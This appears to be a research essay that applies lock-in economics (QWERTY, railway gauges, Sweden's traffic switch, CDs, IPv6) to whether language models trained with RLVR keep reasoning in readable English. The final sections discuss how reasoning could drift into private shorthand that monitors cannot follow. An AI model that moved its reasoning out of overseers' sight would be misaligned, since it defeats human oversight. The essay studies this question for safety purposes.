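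This is a good argument against the idea that QWERTY won by a fluke in one contest, but it is a weaker defence of QWERTY against Dvorak, which arrived about 40 years after the industry had settled on QWERTY. Arthur's model shows why the date matters. Suppose QWERTY is worth 10 to a typist and Dvorak 10.5, and each gains 0.1 for every earlier adopter. If both are available from the start, the first person picks Dvorak and everyone else follows. If 100 people already use QWERTY when Dvorak appears, the next typist chooses between 20 and 10.5, so no one adopts Dvorak even though it is the better layout. QWERTY's win over the Caligraph in 1890 is therefore little evidence of how it would have fared against Dvorak on equal terms.

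In the same example, a big enough advantage would overcome QWERTY's lead. With 100 people on QWERTY, a newcomer would choose Dvorak if it were worth more than 20 to its first user, and each such choice would make Dvorak more attractive to the next newcomer.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the dispute is about what counts as lock-in. David's definition covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. Liebowitz and Margolis's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998) reserves the term for an inferior outcome that persists even though people know of something better and could switch without great expense. QWERTY can therefore be locked in under David's definition but not under Liebowitz and Margolis's.

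Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice persists and does no harm. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one day, for no particular reason, and does so for life. Switching would take some effort and bring no improvement.

In the second degree, people make a sensible choice with the information they have and later regret it. An office that bought QWERTY machines in 1895 could not have known about the Dvorak layout, which dates from 1936. If the gain from switching to Dvorak were smaller than the cost of retraining, the office might regret its original choice but would still be right to keep QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis don't call this inefficient, because nobody could have chosen better at the time and nobody can profitably switch now.

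Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. A better outcome exists, people know or could have known about it, and some workable arrangement would achieve it at a net gain, but they stay with the worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this degree as a market failure, because in the other two neither a government nor anyone else would gain on net from a change.

The office example from the previous section shows how demanding this test is. If 100 offices would each gain 2 by switching together, but none will move first, they miss a total gain of 200. If somebody could organise the switch at a cost of 50, their failure to switch is a third-degree error. If organising it would cost 300, keeping the old standard is the best they can do.

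If the ten-day claim is right, QWERTY is a huge third-degree error. The ergonomic estimates fit the second degree better, because retraining, staff turnover and doubt can offset a gain of around 5%. If Dvorak has no advantage, QWERTY is a first-degree case. The evidence can't fully distinguish the second degree from the first, but it counts heavily against the ten-day claim.

### David's reply

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replies that the critics missed the point of the example. Path dependence requires only that several stable outcomes were possible, and that people reached one of them without choosing it together or giving much weight to the consequences that interest us now. Those outcomes might all be equally efficient. He calls it "just plain silly" to treat the quality of today's keyboard as crucial to the whole theory.

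David is right about the theory. A country that drives on the left is no worse off than one that drives on the right, and only history can explain the difference. But he had called QWERTY the wrong system and repeated the Navy's claim, which is why many readers cared about the story. His defence preserves the idea of path dependence but gives up most of the evidence that the keyboard seemed to provide for its strength.

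David also disputes who has the burden of proof. Economic theory gives no general reason to expect the best product to win in markets where users benefit from each other's choices, so he sees no reason to let those who doubt that QWERTY is inferior assume it is nearly optimal until someone measures the loss. He adds that a comparison of modern keyboards would leave out much of that loss. If typists on manual machines lost time to a poor layout for decades, or manufacturers spent money making up for its faults, those losses count even if they have since stopped.

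The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David calls this argument circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure, which is the point in dispute.

The objection is strong if McCloskey's question is meant to show that QWERTY is the best possible layout. Employers can all act sensibly and still miss a gain, for instance because each expects its retrained typists to leave. But the company with 3,000 typists is much like the single owner of all 100 offices. It buys the machines and decides on the training, so it needn't wait for anyone else, and turnover would have to be extreme to wipe out the gain from a switch that pays for itself in eight weeks. Its inaction is therefore decent evidence against a 40% advantage, but almost no evidence against a 5% one.

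Kay uses the small percentages as evidence against the critics. In a competitive market, a product that performs even 2.3% better than its rival should normally gain market share unless something prevents it. If Dvorak is a few per cent faster and hardly anyone uses it, then the barriers David described must have helped prevent its adoption. This is the best argument that QWERTY is locked in, though it depends on the advantage being real and on a few per cent of typing speed mattering to the people who choose keyboards. Someone who types five hours a week would save about 15 minutes a week from a 5% gain.

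### How far the keyboard case reaches

The history of QWERTY supports a modest version of the lock-in claim. A standard can outlast the problem it was designed to solve. It can also remain in use when an alternative is probably a few per cent better, as long as switching means giving up a practised skill for an uncertain gain. This can last for a very long time, even after the cost of changing the equipment has fallen to almost nothing.

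The history of QWERTY gives no good evidence about how a rival layout that was 40% better would have fared, because the only study that pointed to a gain of that size is unreliable. QWERTY may never have faced a much better layout, so its survival doesn't show that it would have outlasted one. David himself regards the keyboard as a useful illustration, not a typical case, because most technologies are disturbed more often.

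The keyboard comparison therefore lends some support to the lock-in hypothesis for language models when the alternative to English is slightly better or hard to evaluate. But if a private dialect or a stream of vectors would let a model solve many more problems, or solve them with far less compute, the history of QWERTY gives no reason to expect models to keep reasoning in English.

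## Four standards that faced replacement

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied when users will leave an old standard for a new one, and they described two ways a group can get this wrong. Under excess inertia, users stay with the old standard even though all of them would gain by moving. Under excess momentum, users move too readily, and those left behind lose more than those who move gain.

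### Excess inertia and excess momentum

A user can safely switch first only if they know what the others want. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that users who don't know each other's preferences may all keep the old standard even when they would all gain by switching. Suppose two firms would each gain 1 by switching together, but a firm that switched alone would lose 8. If each firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the other prefers the old standard and would stay, then switching first is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8 on average. A firm loses little by waiting, because it can still follow if the other switches. So both wait, and both miss the gain. A firm would have to be about 89% sure of being followed before it switched first.

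These two firms want the same thing, so they could solve the problem by talking. When firms' interests differ, talking can make matters worse. A keen firm might have gone first and led a reluctant one to follow, but it will hold back once it learns that the other is reluctant.

Users also rarely choose at the same time. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider a market in which some people, the installed base, already own equipment for the old standard. If the transition has to be gradual, the first people to adopt the new standard have few others to share it with. They bear most of the burden of temporary incompatibility and may refuse to switch.

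An installed base can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose 100 people own equipment for an old standard and cannot afford to replace it. The standard is worth 10 to each of them, plus 0.1 for every other user. Fifty newcomers then arrive one by one, and each can choose either the old standard or a new one worth 22 plus the same 0.1 per fellow user. The first newcomer would get 20 from the old standard and 22 from the new one, so picks the new one, and the other 49 have even more reason to do so. Each newcomer ends up with 26.9, compared with 24.9 if all 50 had joined the old standard, so together they gain 100. But the 100 existing users, whom Farrell and Saloner call stranded, each miss out on the 5 that 50 more users would have added, so together they lose 500.

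Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that a market can do worse with converters than without them, even though a converter might seem to solve both problems. *The Economics of Networks*, a survey of the field, explains that some people will buy the inferior technology with a converter, which works less well than a fully compatible system. A firm that is the only supplier of one technology may also have a reason to make conversion expensive. In the model in *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, by contrast, competing firms agree to supply converters cheaply unless network effects are very large, and society sometimes gains.

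This work suggests five questions to ask about any attempt to replace a standard already in general use. How large was the gain from switching? How much money and effort did it take? Was there a converter between the old and new standards? Could one body decide for everyone? Could users make the change in small steps?

### Southern railways in 1886

In 1885, about 70% of the railway track in the US South had its rails five feet apart. Nearly all other American railways used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. On the evening of 30 May 1886, the Southern railways stopped their trains, and teams of workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track (Gross, 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*). Traffic resumed on 1 June. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, which matched that of an important connecting railway and was close enough for standard trains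 to use.

The South gained by being able to exchange trains with the rest of the country. The new gauge was not better in itself, and engineers tend to prefer a wider gauge than the standard one because it allows more speed, stability and carrying capacity.

Before 1886, railways converted cars at the border between gauges. A steam hoist lifted each car while workers swapped its wheel assembly for one of the other gauge. This took only a few minutes per car, but a full train could wait a long time for its turn, and the railways had to keep yards full of spare wheels. The converted cars also had to run slowly, because they damaged the track and could tip over on curves.

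Gross estimates that the whole conversion cost at least $1.2 million. One Southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent about 1.6 times as much on the conversion as breaks in gauge had cost it each year in hoists and labour, so it would have recovered its money in under two years, even before counting delays and lost business. The railways also took freight from steamships, which had never had to deal with the gauge. On the shorter routes in Gross's sample, the share of freight that travelled entirely by rail rose from 40% to 56%. The share did not change significantly on longer routes, as one would expect if the cost of changing wheels mattered less on a long trip.

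Gross's model suggests why the railways hadn't converted years earlier, despite returns like these. It has a border railway that connects to the North and an interior railway that lies beyond the border one. If the border railway converts alone, the break in gauge moves to the other end of its line, and goods bound for the interior still have to stop. If the interior railway converts alone, it adds a second break. Both gain if they convert together, but keeping the old gauge is also a stable outcome, because neither wants to go first.

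The Southern railways could coordinate through the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that had been fixing freight prices since 1875. Its members agreed in July 1885 to convert and settled the details the following February. Gross argues that price-fixing also helped, because under competition the railways would have had to pass the savings on to customers and could not have recovered the cost of converting. The cartel did maintain its prices after the conversion, and total freight on the sampled routes did not measurably grow.

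The cartel probably brought the conversion forward, but it may not have been essential. Two large lines between the Midwest and the South converted without it, the Illinois Central in 1881 and the Mobile & Ohio in 1885. Regions with other gauges had also adopted the standard gauge by the early 1880s. Gross accepts that the South might have converted anyway, though perhaps later and less completely.

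### Sweden changes sides in 1967

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by Baldwin, an official of the US Department of Transportation, reports that about 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955 and that planners expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish drivers abroad and foreign drivers in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings. Officials blamed the difference in traffic rules, although Baldwin describes this as an assumption.

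No driver could have made this change alone, and no converter would have let some cars keep left while others kept right. Parliament could decide for everyone, but it took about 40 years to do so after considering the first bill in the 1920s. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in May 1963, by almost six votes to one.

The referendum makes this a poor example of excess inertia. Voters could have chosen to switch together and refused, so the obstacle was not a failure to coordinate. They may have been right about their own interests, since everyone would have to relearn a habit while the benefits went mainly to people who crossed the border. In a poll two months after the change, 57% were in favour and 20% were against. Baldwin suggests that some of those in favour may have just accepted the inevitable.

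Delay made the change much more expensive. Officials estimated in 1943 that it would cost 16 million kronor. The estimate rose to 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959, and the final cost was over 600 million, or about $120 million. Inflation explains part of the rise, but Sweden also had many more vehicles and roads to convert. That was about 5% of what the country spent on motor transport in a year, and the government raised most of the money for the change through a special vehicle tax. Growing border traffic also made the switch more beneficial over time, so it is hard to say whether Sweden should have switched earlier.

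The rule had to change in a single morning, but most of the equipment could be replaced before or after it. Bus companies bought 1,500 new buses with doors on both sides, which could run before and after the switch. More than half of the 4,020 new buses replaced vehicles due to retire anyway, and the companies withdrew only about 1,000 buses at least a year early. Road crews put up new signs in advance and covered many of them. They painted the new road markings in white, and drivers followed the old yellow ones until the day of the switch.

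Drivers themselves could not prepare gradually. In simulations, people who switched from the left to the right and back again made more mistakes than people who stayed on the left. The planners therefore decided against training drivers in advance. After the change, the average driver mistakenly drove on the left at least once. Even so, fatal accidents in the first two months were well below normal, probably in part because the government had also lowered speed limits.

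### The compact disc and the vinyl record

The first compact disc went on sale in Japan on 1 October 1982 (Michigan Public, *The CD, At 30, Is Feeling Its Age*, 2012), and the format reached the United States in 1983. CD players and turntables could not play each other's discs. *The Dynamics of Technological Adoption in Hardware/Software Systems* (Gandal, Kende and Rob, 1997) describes the resulting waiting game, in which listeners hesitated to buy a player until there were enough titles, and record companies hesitated to invest in CDs until enough people owned players.

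Falling prices gave listeners another reason to wait. If a player costs $300 this year and will cost $240 next year, a listener should buy it now only if a year of listening is worth more than the $60 saved by waiting. Each new title makes that year of listening more valuable, so more people buy players, and record companies then have more reason to release titles. Gandal and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to US data from 1985 to 1992 and found that more titles increased sales of players and more players increased the release of titles. A simpler statistical test found only the first effect. They reject that result as implausible, so the finding that both effects occurred depends partly on accepting their model.

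Over the same period, the price of a player of a given quality fell by 36%, or by about half after inflation. Sony and Philips, which developed the technology, also licensed it widely to encourage other firms to adopt it. This is the kind of early support from an owner that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind.

The CD soon overtook vinyl. In 1987, US sales at list prices were $1.60 billion for CDs and $793 million for LPs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Record Industry Sales Spin Up*. MTV's *Digital Flashback* reports that the two formats sold almost the same number of copies that year, with vinyl slightly ahead, so the average CD had about twice the list price of the average LP. Listeners must have thought CDs were considerably better to pay so much more for them. In 1988, CDs outsold vinyl by 150 million to 72 million.

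This fast switch needed no central decision, because each listener could make it in small steps. Someone with 200 records could keep the turntable, connect a CD player to the same amplifier, and buy new albums on CD. A CD sounded just as good whether or not anyone else owned a player. Some listeners rebought their old albums on CD, but nobody had to do so to use the new format.

Vinyl was also easier to replace than these figures suggest, because it was already in decline when the CD was replacing it. Cassettes had overtaken it and made up 53% of US music sales by value in 1987. Vinyl didn't disappear, though. Smithsonian magazine's *Vinyl Records Outsell CDs for First Time Since 1987* reports that Americans bought 41 million vinyl records and 33 million CDs in 2022. By then, the CD had lost most of its market to digital music.

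### From IPv4 to IPv6

Every device on the internet needs an address so that others can send it data. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, or IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which limits it to about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers designed IPv6 in 1998 to replace it, with 128-bit addresses that provide more than anyone is likely to need. A device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address.

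The switch to IPv6 is still under way after 28 years. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached its services over IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, estimates a lower share, 42% of users worldwide, in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). It bases this estimate on tests weighted by the number of internet users in each country.

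The share of traffic is lower still. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* reports that IPv6 makes up 40% of traffic at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush points to an exchange in Seattle, where networks pass traffic to each other and only about 10% of it is IPv6. But exchanges probably understate IPv6 use. Jordi Palet notes in a comment on APNIC's article that the big video and web companies use IPv6 and keep copies of their content inside internet providers' own networks. A popular video may cross an exchange once and then reach thousands of viewers.

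The move to IPv6 has been slow partly because a network that pays for it gains little at first. Its customers still want to reach sites and devices that use only IPv4, so it has to support both standards. Few customers would notice any difference. The main benefit, that the internet can keep growing without devices having to share addresses, goes to everyone and arrives gradually.

Engineers also found a way for more devices to share the old addresses. With network address translation, or NAT, all the devices in a house share one public address, and the home router keeps track of which device each reply belongs to. Internet providers do the same for many homes at once. NAT extends IPv4 rather than converting between the two standards, but it reduces the need to switch. If a provider would spend 12 on IPv6 and save 5 a year by no longer being short of addresses, it would recover its money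 in about two and a half years. If NAT solves most of the shortage and reduces the saving to 1 a year, recovering the money takes 12 years.

Other tools have made switching easier. Many networks run both standards, so they can add IPv6 without cutting anyone off. Companies such as Cloudflare can offer a website over both standards even if the website's own servers support only one. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of measured website hosts are now available over IPv6, mainly because of a few large companies, which can each switch many sites with a single decision.

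Nobody can order the whole internet to move to IPv6. APNIC denies that the slow pace is a failure, since providers that had invested heavily in IPv4 sensibly wanted to recoup that investment. Newer providers without such an investment, like Reliance Jio in India, often built their networks around IPv6 from the start, as one would expect if sunk costs were a large part of the obstacle. But each provider that stays on IPv4 forces others to keep supporting it, and has no reason to consider what that costs them. Some of the delay may therefore be excess inertia, even if every provider has acted sensibly.

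IPv6 adoption varies greatly between countries. Ford puts it at 73% in France, 72% in India and 10% in Spain. In Brazil it is 60%, which Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* attributes to two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training.

### When incumbents fall

| | Southern gauge | Swedish traffic | Vinyl to CD | IPv4 to IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
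| **How large was the gain?** | Large; one railway could recover its cost in under two years | Moderate, and growing with border traffic | Large enough for buyers to pay about double per disc | Large for the internet, small for the first networks |
| **What did switching cost?** | At least $1.2 million | Over 600 million kronor | A player, then discs | No reliable total; spread over many networks |
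| **Did a converter exist?** | Yes, but slow and costly | No | No, but listeners could keep both machines | Yes, and NAT stretched the old standard |
| **Could one body decide?** | Mostly, through a cartel | Yes | No, though two firms led | No |
| **Were small steps possible?** | Rarely worthwhile | Only in preparing equipment | Yes | Yes |
| **How fast was the change?** | Two days | One morning | Ahead of vinyl in US revenue within five years | About half of users after 28 years |

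Users abandoned old standards quickly in two different ways. In the South and in Sweden, they had to switch together, and little changed on most of the network until a single body made the decision. The switch then took hours or days. Music listeners switched one at a time, and did so quickly because each purchase was worthwhile for the buyer. IPv6 can also be adopted gradually, but early adopters gain little, and no central body can make up for that.

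The total cost of switching explains much less. Sweden paid 600 million kronor and completed its switch, while a network that needs only a modest upgrade may put off IPv6 for years. It matters more whether whoever pays for the change also benefits from it. The cartel could keep its members' savings, and a listener who bought a CD player enjoyed it. Typists could also have left QWERTY one at a time, but they probably had much less to gain.

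Converters can help a new standard replace an old one, or help the old one survive. Running IPv6 alongside IPv4 makes it safer to add IPv6, and buses with doors on both sides let Swedish companies prepare early for driving on the right. Changing train wheels at the border and sharing IPv4 addresses both made the old standard easier to live with. The cost of changing wheels rose with every extra train, so growing trade made the old gauge harder to justify. An old standard can last much longer if its converter stays cheap as use grows.

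Four chosen cases can illustrate a theory, but they cannot show how often established standards are replaced. Three of these four ended in a completed switch or a clear defeat for the old standard, and such events are better documented than proposals nobody adopted. With five questions and only four cases, other explanations could fit the same facts.

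## What it costs a model to leave the language it was pretrained on

During RLVR, two obstacles can keep a model's reasoning in the language of its pretraining. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that switching to another language carries a penalty of known size. Even without one, training can reinforce only what the model produces, and a pretrained model almost never produces anything but ordinary language.

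### The price of distance

Many training runs maximise this quantity:

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Developers choose β, which sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given move. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible model looks like under this objective. Take every possible output, multiply its probability in the starting model by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

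new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / total

In the formula, the starting model serves as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The formula comes from work on human feedback, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also derives it for RLVR, which differs only in the source of the reward.

Suppose a model reasons in English except in one attempt in a million, when it uses an unreadable style. English attempts succeed 70% of the time and unreadable ones 80%. If we treat each style as a single output whose reward is its success rate, training multiplies the odds of the unreadable style by exp(0.10/β).

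| β | Multiplier on the odds | Final share of unreadable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | about 485 million | 99.8% |

The result changes so abruptly because halving β squares the multiplier. Switching entirely to a style with starting probability *p* also incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/*p*), which is 13.8β for a style that starts at one in a million. Halving β lowers that penalty from 0.138 to 0.069, which brings it below the gain of 0.10. For a style that starts out a thousand times rarer, the penalty is only 50% larger.

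The example assumes that training can change how often the model uses each style but can't make either style more successful. In real RLVR, each attempt scores 1 or 0, whatever its style. If training could reinforce only the attempts that work, the unreadable style's share would rise only from 1 in a million to about 1.14 in a million, in proportion to the two styles' success rates (80% to 70%). English would then always succeed on the questions it can solve at all, and the unreadable style would take over only on questions where English never succeeds. Real training falls between these extremes, because a model often can't tell in advance which line of reasoning will work. The pull away from English therefore depends less on how often English succeeds at first than on how much training can improve its success rate.

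Actual penalties can be much smaller than those in the table. The Chinese company DeepSeek set β to 0.001 when it trained the reasoning model R1-Zero, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). With that setting, a gain of 1.4 percentage points would offset the penalty for a complete move to a one-in-a-million style. An invented language would incur a far larger penalty than a rare style that the model already has, because the penalty adds up over every surprising token. If each token in a 1,000-token chain of thought were half as likely under the starting model as under the new one, the divergence would be about 693 and the penalty at this β would be 0.69, most of the available reward.

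DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. It explained that a long run can take a model far from its starting point, and that it wanted to balance stability with room to explore. In the example with β at 0.01, the first round ends with 2.2% of outputs in the unreadable style. If that model becomes the new reference, a second round ends at 99.8%, the same result as halving β. Real runs don't reach the optimum between replacements, but a penalty with a moving reference limits how fast a model moves more than how far it eventually goes.

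Other developers leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training method, drops it, saying the restriction isn't needed because a model learning long chains of thought can diverge far from its starting point. With no penalty, the optimum in the example is entirely unreadable, however small the advantage. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that reward alone favours putting all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and cite work on tasks from translation to code generation in which text became less fluent and less varied.

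Developers may still want a penalty for reasons unrelated to readability. *APO* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, compared training with and without one. The model without the penalty did better on a reasoning test at most steps, then got worse as it forgot earlier knowledge. The model with the penalty improved steadily and stayed ahead on general tests. A penalty used to preserve a model's earlier knowledge could also preserve its English.

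### Styles that a model has to try first

At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts over the whole run. In that many attempts, a style with a fixed probability of one in a million would appear about five times, and a style with a probability of one in a billion would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing at all. This exploration barrier grows much faster than the KL penalty as a style gets rarer. Going from one in a million to one in a billion raises the penalty by half but multiplies the number of attempts needed to find the style by a thousand.

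A standard language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so in principle it can produce any style. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct outputs are nonetheless so improbable that they effectively never appear in any realistic number of samples.

A rare style must also do better than the other attempts at the same question to be reinforced. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each of 16 attempts at a question with the rest of the group. If all 16 succeed, none is reinforced. If 12 succeed, each of them scores about 0.6 standard deviations above the group's average, while a single success among 15 failures scores almost 3.9. An unreadable attempt that happens to succeed therefore gets the most reinforcement when all the English attempts at that question fail.

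GRPO raises the probability of what the model wrote in successful attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in failed ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that a feature of the text gains ground only if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures at the same question. If eight attempts succeed and eight fail, and all 16 are in English, then English gains nothing. On this account, the reward doesn't keep reinforcing English, which persists because nothing pushes the model away from it. This also suggests testing whether odd words like those in OpenAI's o3 are more common in correct attempts than in failed ones.

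The exploration barrier blocks large jumps much better than small steps. Suppose the unreadable style consists of ten habits, such as leaving out articles, abbreviating names and using one word for several related ideas, and each appears independently in a quarter of attempts. All ten appear together about once in a million attempts, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. But if each habit raises the success rate by one percentage point on its own, training can reinforce them one by one and reach the full ten-point gain, without the model ever having to produce anything rarer than one attempt in four.

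If the habits help only when all ten are present, the model still needs the one-in-a-million attempt. And if the first few make its answers worse, training will remove them before the rest can help. English is then a local optimum in Chua's sense. A KL penalty with a fixed reference is just as large after ten small moves as after one big move to the same place. It is the only one of the two obstacles that resists slow drift, and it stops doing so if developers keep moving the reference or remove the penalty.

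Abdulsalam and colleagues observed a small model taking such a route. They invented a grammar in which each rule replaces a string of letters with a single letter, so that "dff" might become "b". They pretrained a model on sequences of these single-rule steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

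Early in training, the model became more reliable at single steps. After about 5,000 iterations it increasingly merged several rules into one step, and by about 12,500 these merged steps outnumbered the single ones. The pretraining data contained no merged steps. The researchers found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

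A language model under pressure to save tokens could develop a shorthand similarly, since each shortening is useful as soon as it works. But the merged steps remained readable, because each letter kept its meaning and the researchers could check every step against the grammar. The experiment shows that a model can reach improbable behaviour through a series of probable changes, but it doesn't show that such changes make reasoning unreadable.

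### How far RLVR has moved models

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. They used reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained others on the same questions by supervised fine-tuning. When both methods reached the same skill at the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their other abilities, while the fine-tuned ones had lost much more.

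Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs, making some more common and others rarer, while fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from elsewhere. To test this, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it moved about as little as under GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources moved the model about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

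In one of the paper's smaller experiments, a network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by answering with a digit of the same kind. Any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4, just as any wording is correct in RLVR if it leads to the right answer. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while keeping the network closer to its original answers than fine-tuning on an arbitrary set of correct ones did. The paper also proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under some simplifying conditions, this kind of training converges on the perfect-scoring solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

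This is a good reason to expect English from a model that could reason equally well in English or in gibberish. But if no English reasoning solves a task, the nearest model that does solve it may be far from the starting model and may write something else. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models, and the R1 and DAPO papers both report that long training runs can move a model far from where it started.

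KL divergence is an imperfect guide to what a model loses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that GRPO moved models less than fine-tuning did, but the correlation between KL divergence and lost ability was only 0.52. A model could diverge a fair amount and remain readable, or diverge slightly and lose something important to a reader.

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR produces anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it is mostly behaviour sharpening, which makes existing behaviour more frequent without creating new behaviour. They counted how many questions a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models did better after RLVR when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model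 solved about 9% more of the questions in 128 attempts before RLVR than after.

A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K arithmetic problems. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid chain of thought.

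They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Under the original model, the reasoning written after RLVR had about the same perplexity as the more typical part of the original model's own writing. This is the most direct evidence in the study that RLVR had not changed the model's language, though it comes from just two competition problems. A small KL penalty (β = 0.001) didn't preserve the original model's range. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, but the model solved far fewer questions in 128 attempts.

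Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their 2025 paper on ProRL, a method for much longer training. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, ProRL can let a model solve some problems that the original model fails even after a great many attempts. ProRL includes a KL penalty, and its developers periodically reset the reference model, as DeepSeek did.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProRL, tested its models on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. After prolonged training, the later version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Much of the benefit was greater reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the original, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

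Their perplexity results leave it unclear whether the model's language drifted. On 2024 competition problems that neither model solved, reasoning by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a perplexity of 8.76 under the original model and 14.91 under ProRL, so longer training had made another model's prose harder to predict. This increase could be an early sign of drift, but it would also appear if the model had settled into one readable style of its own.

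It is easier to see in chess which options gain probability. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used RLVR on puzzles. They tracked the probability of every legal move in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. A simple sharpening rule, which multiplies all differences in log-probability by the same factor, explained 56% of the variation after 750 steps.

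This counts against the idea that RLVR only sharpens. Still, a move with a 4% probability turns up about once in 25 attempts, 40,000 times as often as the unreadable style in the earlier example. The chess models also reasoned in sequences of moves, so they had no natural language to abandon.

These studies support the idea that models are biased towards familiar behaviour, and that the bias weakens when familiar behaviour keeps failing and training goes on for long enough. None was designed to measure whether reasoning stays readable, which is a separate question because a model can explain a new strategy in plain English or repeat an old one in private shorthand. Most of the models were small, and leading developers can use far more reinforcement learning, so the studies are probably better evidence of the bias's direction than of its strength in the latest models.

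### Who has to change together?

A model uses the same weights to write its chain of thought and to read it, so a word can take on a new meaning without a separate party having to agree. If training makes the model more likely to write "lantern" for a running total, the same update can change how later passes respond to "lantern". QWERTY persisted partly because typists and employers had to switch together, and a single model doesn't face that coordination problem.

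A training run is like the owner in the example of the 100 offices, who can switch them all at once. But the owner could compare the final payoffs, whereas training follows whatever improves the reward now. This makes it more like Arthur's adopters, who passed over the technology whose payoff started at 4 because the other's started at 10. The skill already built up in pretraining and the difficulty of finding something better through small changes protect English inside the model.

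A developer can accept an early loss in performance for the sake of a later gain. Yue and colleagues found that a small model could go beyond its original range when it learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Examples of reasoning in a new medium could get a model past the exploration barrier in the same way, if anyone had them. Typists each had to practise separately, but a developer can easily copy a retrained model and keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

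| Source of persistence | Inside one model | Between the model and others |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk learning | Strong, since pretraining built the skill | Graders, monitors and people have learned ordinary language |
| Benefits from other users | Missing, since the same weights write and read | Strong wherever someone else needs the reasoning |
| Failure to coordinate | Missing, since one training run changes both sides | Possible when separate firms own the models and tools |

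A common standard becomes useful again when others need to read the model's reasoning. A monitor has to follow the reasoning to flag misbehaviour, a user may want to see why a model recommended something, and several models working on one project may need each other's notes. Private dialects are a poor substitute because they can differ even between models with the same origin. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found that for two of three small models, separate RLVR runs produced reasoning that was harder for sister models to follow than reasoning from separate fine-tuning runs. Tools require less, since a search engine only needs a query in the right form, however the model decided on it.

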